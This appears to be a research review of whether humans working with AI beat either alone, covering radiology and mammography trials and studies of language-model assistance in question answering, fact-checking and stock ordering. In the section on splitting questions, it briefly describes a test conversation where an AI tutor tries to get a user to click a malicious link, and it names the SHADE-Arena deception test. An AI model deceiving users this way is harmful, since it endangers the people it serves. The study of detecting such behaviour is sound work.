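Underweighting alone makes the AI less useful but not harmful. If the radiologist in the second example allowed for the overlap but underweighted the AI, with b at 0.26 and d at 1, their probability would fall from 20% to about 19%, part of the way to the correct 17%. A radiologist who only underweights the AI always moves towards the correct probability without passing it. If that move changes their decision, the correct probability would have changed it too.

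A person who ignores the overlap loses this protection, because they can overshoot or move in the wrong direction. The radiologists' recommendations suggest that they typically considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding. Someone with these priorities should recommend follow-up when the probability is above one third. Suppose a radiologist starts at 25% and sees the same AI prediction as before, with a correct multiplier of 0.8. The correct probability is 21%, so no follow-up is needed. The modelled radiologist instead goes up to 35% and recommends follow-up, although they would have made the right decision without the AI.

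Agarwal and colleagues' proof that underweighting is harmless covers only d = 1, and they treat their estimate of 0.88 as close enough. But a d below 1 can also do harm, because it pulls every probability towards 50%. A radiologist at 32% who saw an AI prediction containing no information would move to 34%, crossing the one-third line. This effect is small compared with the effect of ignoring the overlap.

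### How much of the possible improvement did radiologists obtain?

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the unaided readings by comparing the multiplier that ignores overlap with the one that allows for it. If the two multipliers point in the same direction, the AI should help, unless ignoring the overlap exaggerates the evidence, in which case it could help or hurt. If they point in opposite directions, as 4 and 0.8 do, the AI should hurt.

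The table shows the change in deviation when the radiologist sees the AI's prediction, so negative numbers are improvements. The last row, calculated from the published figures, weights each group by its share of readings.

| Predicted effect of the AI | Share of readings | Observed | Optimal updater | Underweighting only | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
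| Could go either way | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Harms | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 | +0.023 |
| *All readings* | 100% | +0.002 | −0.077 | −0.054 | +0.001 |

An optimal updater would have reduced the average deviation by about 0.077, roughly a third of its starting value. The radiologists' deviation was essentially unchanged, so they got none of that improvement.

This starts from the unaided human rather than the better single member, so it is not a realized share as defined earlier. The AI had a higher AUC than most of these radiologists. Starting from the AI would leave much less to gain, and the radiologists' share would probably be negative.

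The figure of 0.077 is also too high an estimate of what the AI's evidence could contribute, because the optimal updater corrects errors in the radiologists' own probabilities too. The radiologists tended to give probabilities that were too high. In a separate check, Agarwal and colleagues rescaled each radiologist's probabilities to match how often the findings were present. This reduced the average deviation from 0.226 to 0.187 without the AI. That reduction is about half of 0.077, although it is probably inflated because the researchers fitted the rescaling to the same cases. Even with rescaled probabilities, seeing the AI's predictions made no difference on average.

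Only the model with both mistakes predicts the right direction of change in all three groups, but the changes it predicts are much smaller than those the radiologists showed. Ordinary variation between readings may explain part of the difference. A reading often falls into the first group because the radiologist's unaided probability was unusually far off, and a second attempt would tend to be closer anyway. In the third group, a second attempt should also tend to be better, yet the radiologists did worse with the AI, so this group is the best evidence that they used the AI's predictions wrongly.

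We cannot tell from the table exactly how much of the loss came from ignoring the overlap and how much from underweighting, because the two models also differ in their estimates of b (0.53 and 0.26). Underweighting alone would have left an improvement of 0.054, but that does not establish that ignoring the overlap did more harm.

### How certain are the two mistakes?

The evidence that radiologists underweight the AI depends on taking their stated probabilities literally. When Agarwal and colleagues used rescaled probabilities for the unaided readings, the weights in the preferred model were 0.60 on the AI (b) and 0.64 on the radiologists' own evidence (d). By that estimate, radiologists would hardly be underweighting the AI. The version that ignores overlap still fitted better than the other two, though all three fitted much worse than before. The finding that radiologists neglect signal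 dependence is therefore more secure than the finding that they underweight the AI.

People also underweighted an AI's evidence in an experiment outside medicine. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 US residents looked at photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person was to be over 21. They then saw an AI's verdict, "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time, and the participants' first answers were right 61% of the time. In the same type of model, participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.51 and their own evidence a weight of 0.78.

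But Kovach and colleagues also found that the model describes people's behaviour rather poorly. Under the model, someone who is almost certain should barely change their answer. In fact, people moved furthest when the AI contradicted a confident answer, and hardly at all when it agreed with one. A simpler rule fitted average behaviour much better, in which people keep their answer if the AI agrees and otherwise move part of the way towards 50%.

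The log-odds model and the simpler rule can make very different predictions. If someone gives a 2% chance that a person is over 21 and the AI says "over 21", the estimated log-odds model predicts that they will change their answer to about 8%, while the simpler rule predicts 29%. The simpler rule accounted for 91% of the predictable variation in people's average answers, compared with 42% for the log-odds model. But the log-odds model described about a third of individuals better.

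Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' data and found signs of the same pattern when the AI was fairly confident. Agarwal and colleagues had tested a more flexible version of their formula and found that it implied nearly the same decisions. But before taking logarithms, they raised probabilities below 5% to 5% and lowered those above 95% to 95%. Their test therefore reveals little about very confident radiologists, for whom the two rules differ most. The values 0.26 and 0.88 are best read as a summary of average behaviour, not a description of how radiologists think.

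It is also unclear why people underweight the AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists combine the evidence badly or misjudge the AI's accuracy. In the experiment with faces, half the participants learned how the AI had been trained and how often it was right for each age group. They revised their answers much as the others did, which suggests that a lack of information about accuracy is not the main cause, at least for laypeople.

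### Does the result depend on the specialists' opinions?

An AI or a radiologist who disagreed with the five specialists could be right, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other standards. The table shows how adding either the AI's predictions or the clinical history to the X-ray changed the deviation. Each effect has a standard error of 0.003 or 0.004, so differences of less than about 0.008 could be due to chance.

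| Standard of correctness | AI's AUC better than | Effect of AI | Effect of clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average above 50% (main standard) | 78% of radiologists | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Same, clear cases only | 61% | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| Specialists' average above 30% | 78% | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| Specialists' average probability itself | – | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| Other participants, who saw the clinical history | 43% | +0.008 | −0.014 |
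| Other participants, who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +0.019 | +0.003 |

Under every standard, the AI's predictions made no clear difference, helped very slightly or did harm, so the finding that assistance brought no substantial benefit does not depend on which standard is used.

The AI's superiority depends on who sets the standard. The AI beat 78% of radiologists when five specialists set it, but fewer than half when the other participants did. The second standard may favour the radiologists, because it counts any mistake that most of them share as correct. The specialists' greater experience is a good reason to prefer their verdicts, although the 78% figure still measures only agreement with them.

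The benefit of clinical history also depends on the standard, and it disappears when the people who set the standard saw only the X-ray. It was realistic for the specialists to use the history, because doctors should use it. But readers who have the same information as the people who set the standard should agree with them more often, so part of the measured benefit may come from that shared information and not from getting closer to the truth.

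### An old AI and an artificial setting

CheXpert dates from 2019, and newer systems can do more than display a probability. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes an AI that also writes out its reasoning and drafts a report. With its help, expert radiologists needed about 2.5 minutes for an abnormal case instead of 5.5. They rated the system highly, but their first conclusions often matched the AI's, so the time saved does not show that they got better at combining its evidence with their own.

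A more accurate AI could raise or lower the average result. It would probably give fewer predictions in the middle of the range, where CheXpert's did harm, and more close to zero, where they helped. But radiologists who gave a better AI the same low weight would also waste more of its information. If the AI explained its reasoning in writing, radiologists might more easily notice when it had reacted to the same shadow as they had. The experiment with CheXpert can't show what effect either change would have.

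The setting was also artificial. The radiologists used sliders instead of writing reports, no patient's treatment depended on their answers, and they had to make follow-up decisions that are usually left to the treating doctor. Still, they seem to have worked about as carefully as they would in a hospital. Without the AI, they disagreed with the specialists in about 19% of cases, the same rate as the radiologists who had originally read these X-rays at Stanford. Giving some participants the chance to win a $120 bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference.

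Fear of missing a disease might lead radiologists to raise their probabilities after a worrying prediction but never lower them after a reassuring one. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with a model in which radiologists always report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. That model fitted worse, and it cannot explain why radiologists lowered their probabilities and became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

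The order of the readings does not explain the result either, since the effects were similar in all three designs. The AI also brought no clear benefit when the researchers looked only at the first condition each person encountered in designs 1 and 2, which no earlier condition could have influenced. But this comparison uses too little of the data to rule out a moderate benefit.

The training may have been too brief for participants to learn when the AI adds something new. They read instructions, watched a video, looked at 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, and had to answer questions about the tool correctly before they could start. But practice alone did not seem to help. The radiologists in design 2 each read 120 cases with the AI over at least six weeks, and the AI's effect on their accuracy did not improve from session to session.

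Agarwal and colleagues say that longer training or feedback on individual readings might correct the mistakes, but the experiment tested neither. They recommend leaving most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone as long as the mistakes persist.

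## Do other radiology studies find the same?

The chest X-ray experiment found no average benefit from the AI, but some radiologists gained and others lost. Two later papers on who gained reanalyse data from the same experiment, so they are not independent replications.

### Who gained from the AI?

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. They measured how far each radiologist's probabilities were from the specialists', on a scale from 0 to 100. With the AI, the change in individual radiologists' average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase. Some of this spread is due to chance. When the researchers corrected for that, the half who benefited most improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

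Radiologists with more than six years of practice benefited no more from the AI than those with less. Specializing in chest imaging or having used AI tools before made no detectable difference either, and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit.

The result for accuracy depends on using separate cases to measure readers' skill and their benefit from AI. If researchers use the same cases for both, chance variation between readings makes weaker readers seem to gain more. When Yu and colleagues deliberately did this, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about 0.3 points of improvement, but the relationship was no longer distinguishable from zero when they used separate cases.

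Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, took the same precaution but included all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 95% sure on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points. Martin scored yes-or-no answers instead of errors in probability, and accuracy across the 15 findings was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it.

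Among equally accurate radiologists, each standard deviation of better calibration went with an extra gain of 0.5 points, as large as the average gain. Less accurate radiologists gained more than equally well-calibrated colleagues, by 0.7 points per standard deviation of accuracy. When Martin left calibration out, this link between accuracy and gain was half as strong and not clearly different from zero. Accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated, so the two effects partly cancelled out. This may be one reason Yu and colleagues found no reliable link between accuracy and benefit.

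Martin's result is only suggestive. In the 140 radiologists who roughly match the earlier sample, both relationships are weaker and either could be due to chance. The link with calibration is also clear on its own in only one of the three designs, where radiologists read a case without the AI and then again with it. In that design, radiologists who know when they are unsure might benefit from a second look even without the AI. However, Martin and other researchers had earlier found the same two relationships among online participants who judged people's ages from photographs, which supports the result.

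People can have a small average gap between confidence and accuracy without knowing which of their answers are doubtful. A radiologist who is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time has no gap, but their confidence doesn't show when they should listen to the AI. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) used a more relevant measure, the difference in accuracy between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. For 11 radiologists and a model, this difference averaged 16 points when each worked alone and 33 points when each had the other's support. Calibration may therefore be partly a result of the collaboration, not just a trait people bring to it.

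Pooled results from other kinds of imaging also give little evidence that AI mainly helps weaker readers. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast X-rays, found that AI did not significantly improve the performance of junior or senior radiologists. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior clinicians with AI still performed worse than senior clinicians with AI, once the analysis adjusted for image type.

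### When the AI is wrong

The AI's errors predicted the effect of assistance much more clearly than any trait of the radiologists. In the data Yu and colleagues analysed, radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists'. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, which happened in only 371 readings, radiologists' errors grew by about 17 points.

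The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points too high increased radiologists' errors by 2.9 points, but predictions that were too low by the same amount reduced them by 2.7 points. A likely explanation is that the radiologists' own probabilities tended to be too high, so a prediction that was too low still moved them in the right direction.

Other researchers have tested this by planting errors in the AI's output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known example, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion while seeing a suggested rating. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

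| Experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, but they overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. They compare performance with wrong suggestions to performance with right ones, so they also include whatever help the right ones gave. Still, the fall from 82% to 46% among the most experienced group makes it hard to believe that expertise alone protects people from wrong suggestions.

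*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) did include readings without AI. Six radiologists judged the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first alone and then three times with sham AI results, of which 12 were wrong. According to the summary in *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, wrong results led radiologists to raise more false alarms. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the study had only six readers and 12 planted errors.

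Later work suggests that the harm depends on the kind of error as well as on the reader. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in brain arteries) on 20 scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

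An AI's missed cancers can mislead radiologists more than its false alarms do. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an experiment by Adnan Taib and colleagues with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. When the AI missed the cancer, radiologists found it 71% of the time without AI but only 39% of the time with it. Eye tracking showed that they also searched those images slightly less with AI. The false alarms did no harm, as radiologists correctly cleared 39% of those patients with AI, compared with 21% without it.

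The AI was wrong on nearly half of these cases, far more often than a usable screening tool would be, and the radiologists had little experience of working with it. With more experience, they might have learned to distrust it when it flagged nothing. But an AI that is almost always right in daily work gives people less reason to keep searching.

### When readers dismiss correct flags

Screening programmes provide evidence of the opposite error. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a panel discusses the suspicious ones and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues studied a Swedish trial with 54,991 women in which an AI acted as a third, independent reader. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to the panel.

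| Who flagged the mammogram | Flags | Recalls | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 |

When only the AI flagged a woman, panels recalled her about a third as often as when only one radiologist did, but the women recalled after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Panels also recalled women more often when two radiologists flagged them than when one radiologist and the AI did, but far fewer of the recalls after flags from two radiologists found cancer.

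This suggests, but doesn't prove, that panels demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags. The figures are averages, so the panels may have recalled the few AI-flagged women with obvious signs of cancer and correctly dismissed the rest. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that Dembrower and colleagues note the AI may flag signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. The panels did not recall 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged, and follow-up is needed to show how many of them had cancer.

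In another study, radiologists dismissed an even larger share of the AI's flags, apparently with good reason. *GEMINI* (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*) used an AI to flag 1,345 additional mammograms for review. Senior readers recalled 55 of the women, of whom 11 (20%) had cancer. That is close to the centre's usual 21.9%, so there is no sign that the readers held the AI's flags to a stricter standard. They dismissed over half of the flags after looking at the women's earlier mammograms. A simulation with a stricter AI threshold produced a third fewer flags and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers.

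Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, could check whether dismissed flags were cancers, because they used old mammograms from British women whose later health was known. They compared two human readers with one human reader plus an AI from Google, using mammograms from 45,602 women at two screening centres. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then made the final decision (arbitration) on cases referred under each centre's rules. The study also counted cancers found in the following three years, through symptoms or at the next screening.

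Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in detecting cancer earlier. Before arbitration, at least one reader had flagged 65.4% of the 723 women with cancer when the AI was the second reader, compared with 55.7% when both readers were human. That is a difference of about 70 women. After arbitration, the figures were 49.2% and 48.0%, a difference of about 9 women.

In 93 cases the AI had correctly flagged a woman with cancer and the arbitrators overruled it. Doctors had originally found only 13 of these cancers at that screening. Another 28 appeared between screenings, and 52 were found at the next one. Many of the dismissals are understandable. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women. In 36 of these cases the AI had marked only the wrong place, and in another 20 it had marked the right place but also at least one wrong one. For three quarters of the 93 women,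 readers also had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, and an unchanged image would have seemed reassuring.

The arbitrators dismissed the AI's flags for 93 women with cancer, but they also correctly overruled it in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases in which it had flagged a woman without cancer. Accepting every AI flag would have caught the cancer in those 93 women but also caused 2,307 more unnecessary recalls, about 25 for each woman with cancer. Whether the arbitrators were too sceptical depends on how many unnecessary recalls an earlier diagnosis is worth, and on whether they could have distinguished the correct flags from the false ones.

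### How can the same reader make both errors?

Radiologists give the AI too little weight and yet follow it into errors. A fixed, low weight can produce both. Suppose a radiologist recalls any patient whose chance of disease they estimate is above 33%. After seeing the AI's probability, they always move their estimate a quarter of the way towards it, although moving halfway would give the best results overall.

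| | Radiologist alone | AI | After moving a quarter of the way | After moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with the disease | 5% | 85% | 25%, no recall | 45%, recall |
| Patient without the disease | 25% | 65% | 35%, recall | 45%, recall |

The radiologist misses the first patient by giving the AI too little weight, then recalls the second unnecessarily because the AI was wrong, which would have happened even with the ideal weight. Anyone who uses an imperfect AI will sometimes follow it into a mistake, so such a mistake does not show that they trusted it too much. Experiments with planted errors mostly measure whether people can keep a right answer (their RSR), and counts of dismissed flags measure whether they accept useful corrections (their RAIR). Neither is enough on its own to tell whether the weight is too high or too low.

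People may also give different weights to different AI outputs. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, radiologists coped well with false alarms but missed cancers that the AI did not flag. This may be because most flags in screening are false and each marks a place to check, so it is easy to be sceptical of them, whereas a scan with no flag gives the reader nothing specific to check. The same reader could therefore give too little weight to the AI's flags and too much to their absence. Averages over several readers can also mix people who hardly respond to the AI with people who follow it closely, as the inexperienced readers of the brain scans did.

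*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found both errors in one group of four radiologists. The radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of them with cancer, after either an AI or another radiologist had marked suspicious areas. They were stricter with the AI. After accounting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had done that reading. Telling the radiologists who had done the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 14% to 19%.

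The AI alone was right for 74.0% of breasts, and the radiologists who did first readings were right for 84.5%. When the AI read first and a radiologist reviewed its marks, the final accuracy was 80.8%. If the reviewing radiologists were as good alone as the first readers, the realized share of the possible gain was negative. The reviewers dismissed 13 correct AI findings. They removed only 81 of the AI's 177 false marks on harmless specks of calcium, and 9 of its 42 false marks on harmless lumps. The loss here came mainly from accepting too many of the weaker AI's false alarms.

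### Can AI improve screening anyway?

Two very large studies found that screening with AI support detected more cancers than screening by two radiologists without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of routine screening in Germany.

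| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 |
| Who got AI support | Decided at random | Radiologists chose for each case |
| What the AI did | Sorted mammograms into single or double reading, and highlighted suspicious areas | Labelled clearly normal mammograms, and warned radiologists who had passed a very suspicious one |
| Cancers found at screening | 29% more | 18% more |
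| False alarms | 1.5% of women without cancer in both groups | Recalls per 1,000 women: 37.4 with AI, 38.3 without |

In MASAI, AI support did not leave more cancers to surface between screenings, which was the study's main question. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out a substantial increase. With AI, screening caught 80.5% of all the cancers that had appeared by the next round, compared with 73.8% without it. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* adds that the AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

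The improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer between screenings. The other additional cancers might otherwise have been diagnosed at the next screening or later, but some may have been slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. We can't tell from these results how many.

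Radiologists in PRAIM could choose which software to use for each case. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms it had labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the others. This left the comparison group with more suspicious cases, so the raw detection rates were close, at 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's label and for which radiologists had read the case, the rates were 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. The adjustment may not account for every difference between the groups, but detection was also higher with AI in the randomized Swedish trial.

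Neither result requires radiologists to be good at combining the AI's evidence with their own. In MASAI, the AI determined which mammograms got a second reader, so it improved the use of radiologists' time before they had to weigh its opinion. In PRAIM, radiologists first judged each mammogram without a warning. If they judged one normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the software showed them where to look again. They saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The accepted warnings brought a gain even if many of the 1,156 rejected ones were correct. The outcomes of the rejected cases await follow-up.

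Replacing a reader with AI can also work when people act on few of the flags that only the AI raises, as the panels did in the ScreenTrustCAD trial. Eisemann and colleagues cite the trial's main result, that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls. In the British study, one reader plus the AI found about as many cancers as two humans did, and replacing the second reader would have cut total reading time by an estimated 40%, after allowing for more arbitration.

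The German data also show that radiologists rarely found cancer by overruling the AI when it labelled a mammogram normal. In the group with AI support, they recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had that label, and 20 of them (about 1%) had cancer. Of the other women they recalled in that group, 17% had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal, the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without AI, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. But it would have missed the cancers of those 20 women at that screening.

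The realized share can't be calculated from MASAI or PRAIM, because neither had a group in which the AI alone decided whom to recall. Both studies show augmentation, but they don't show whether the programme did better than the AI would have done alone.

Measuring the AI separately is not always enough. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, counted 115 cancers among 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists flagged 105 of them, the AI flagged 102, and 10 were flagged only by the AI. The three together seem to have reached the best-of-both ceiling, but the way the study counted cancers almost guaranteed this. It included a cancer only if the panel had acted on a flag and tests had confirmed it, so any correct flag that the panel dismissed is missing from both the ceiling and the team's score.

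Overall accuracy is also a poor measure in screening, because so few women have cancer. In the British study, a reader who recalled nobody would have been right about 98.4% of the women, more than either arrangement achieved. A useful score has to weigh missed cancers against false alarms, and which member of the team counts as better on its own can depend on the weights chosen. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same Google AI alone at five British screening services. It flagged 54.1% of women with cancer and correctly cleared 94.3% of the others. The AI and human readers together, after arbitration, flagged 49.2% and cleared 96.8%. If the AI performed equally well on the women in the arbitration study, using it alone would have flagged about 35 more women with cancer and caused about 1,100 more false alarms. The team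 therefore did better than the AI only if flagging one more woman with cancer is worth fewer than about 32 extra false alarms.

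## How much is captured when the AI is a language model?

The AI systems in the radiology studies mark an image or give a probability. A language model can answer questions on almost any subject and give its reasons, so researchers can look for complementarity in many more kinds of work. The broadest test is by Xu and colleagues. On their 952 test questions, described earlier, GPT-5-mini alone scored 68.9%, and the available gain was 85 questions, or 8.9 percentage points.

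### Choosing between people and GPT-5-mini by confidence

Xu and colleagues took 1,886 questions from nine tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, reading and the detection of deception, and paid 420 people to answer them. They left a test of simple facts out of the comparison because the AI scored 98.3% on it. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set up their method and the other 952 to test it.

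The people and the AI answered separately, and a fixed rule then picked one of the two answers. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and rated its confidence each time, and the participants rated theirs. The researchers adjusted both ratings to match how often the answers were right. They then tried three rules:

- Use the human answer if the AI's confidence is below a threshold.
- Use it only if, in addition, the humans' confidence is above a threshold of its own.
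- Use it only if the AI's confidence is both below a threshold and no higher than the humans'.

The second and third rules did best, each with 69.3% of answers right. Each gave 4 more right answers than the AI alone, out of a possible gain of 85, so the realized share was about 5%. Three of the 4 came from questions that require searching for facts, and one came from graduate-level science.

Because a rule made the choice, the 5% measures how well confidence ratings identified the AI's errors, not how well people use AI advice. The ratings did poorly at identifying errors on the three tests of deception, where people had the most to add. On those tests, the AI was about as likely to be confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On one of them, SHADE-Arena, the available gain was 22 points, and none of the rules captured any of it.

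Even the 4 extra answers may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues calculate that a study of this size would detect so small an improvement only about 5% of the time. They also report whichever of the three rules did best on the test questions, which slightly inflates the result. The participants were not experts, and experts might have corrected more of the AI's errors in science. Participants could also use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so some of their answers may have contained the same errors as GPT-5-mini's.

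### Showing people the AI's two best answers

In another part of the study, people did see the AI's suggestions. Xu and colleagues picked out the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, roughly the bottom tenth of each test. New participants saw its two most likely answers to these questions, with a short explanation of each. The results cover 122 questions, with three people answering each one:

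| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People shown two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

The suggestions raised human accuracy by 10 points, mainly on questions the AI got right. The smaller rise on the other questions could be due to chance. Assisted participants gave 56 right answers where the AI was wrong and 54 wrong answers where it was right, for a net gain over the AI of 2 answers out of 44 available. As before, the realized share is about 5%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

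Xu and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI too much, because even when it was wrong, they adopted a suggestion in 61% of cases. But the suggestions did not make people less accurate on those questions overall, and the team lost about as much from the 54 right answers people rejected as it gained from the 56 corrections. Majority answers with and without help show both errors, accepting wrong suggestions and rejecting right ones. On 15 questions, the majority was right without help but wrong when shown two wrong suggestions. On 20 others, the suggestions included the right answer, but the majority still chose a wrong one. People tended to favor the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

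The researchers also tried having GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answer those it was confident about, leave the rest to a person and then combine the answers. On questions that require looking up several separate facts, 55% of the final answers were right, compared with 45% for people alone. But this method got all 17 questions about deception wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini's ten smaller questions were all about gardening, the conversation's supposed topic, so nobody was asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

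### Fact-checking with and without the AI's verdict

A similar rule gained more in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot was accurate. The AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the same verdict.

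The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority of the human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the humans were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to the humans raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Handing over doubtful cases raises accuracy only if people are better at them than the AI. In the study by Xu and colleagues, human majorities scored 35.2% on the low-confidence questions, below the AI's 37.7%.

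Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences, each with about 70 raters. Showing the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only method that clearly improved on no help. Average accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, raters did no worse than without help.

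Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but the published averages imply that it lowered their accuracy to about 45% when the AI was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out. The quotations may have helped because they could be relevant even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. But one improvement of this size among nine comparisons is only moderately strong evidence.

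In a larger follow-up, 264 raters saw the search results and quotations. Using their majority answers for the 280 doubtful sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the possible gain was at most 12.3 points. The team captured at least 29% of it, compared with at least 13% when the raters had no help. Both percentages are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

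Part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice, since people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join the follow-up. A later round supports this, because by then unaided individual raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference to these more experienced raters, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. The rule still reached 90.3% with unaided raters, so the team remained more accurate than the AI.

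### Ordering stock

People working with a language model also beat both baselines in a classroom experiment by Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. In a game based on real sales data, 69 participants decided how much of a product to order in each period. Ordering too little loses sales, and ordering too much adds storage costs. Each participant was due to play three products, each with a different kind of help:

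| Who decided | Help or guidance | Profit score |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A standard formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Person | The language model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model | The formula, plus a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Language model | The formula only | 0.482 |
| Formula | None | 0.376 |

People who saw the model's recommendation scored 0.534, about 10% more than the 0.484 that Baek and colleagues report for the better baseline. The realized share can't be calculated because there is no best-of-both ceiling to compare the score with. People in the "human alone" baseline also had a formula's advice, as they would at many companies, so the baseline doesn't show what people would do unaided.

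The participants seem to have added knowledge of the situation. For example, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on the way. The model sometimes missed this too, and people then ordered more than it recommended. They also ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. Giving the model occasional guidance brought no such gain.

Human-AI teams can score higher on average than both the AI and the average person, even if no team beats its better member. Suppose the AI scores 50, half of the people score 40 alone, and the other half score 60. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the teams average 55, above the 50 that the AI and the average person each score alone, but each team only matches the better of its two members.

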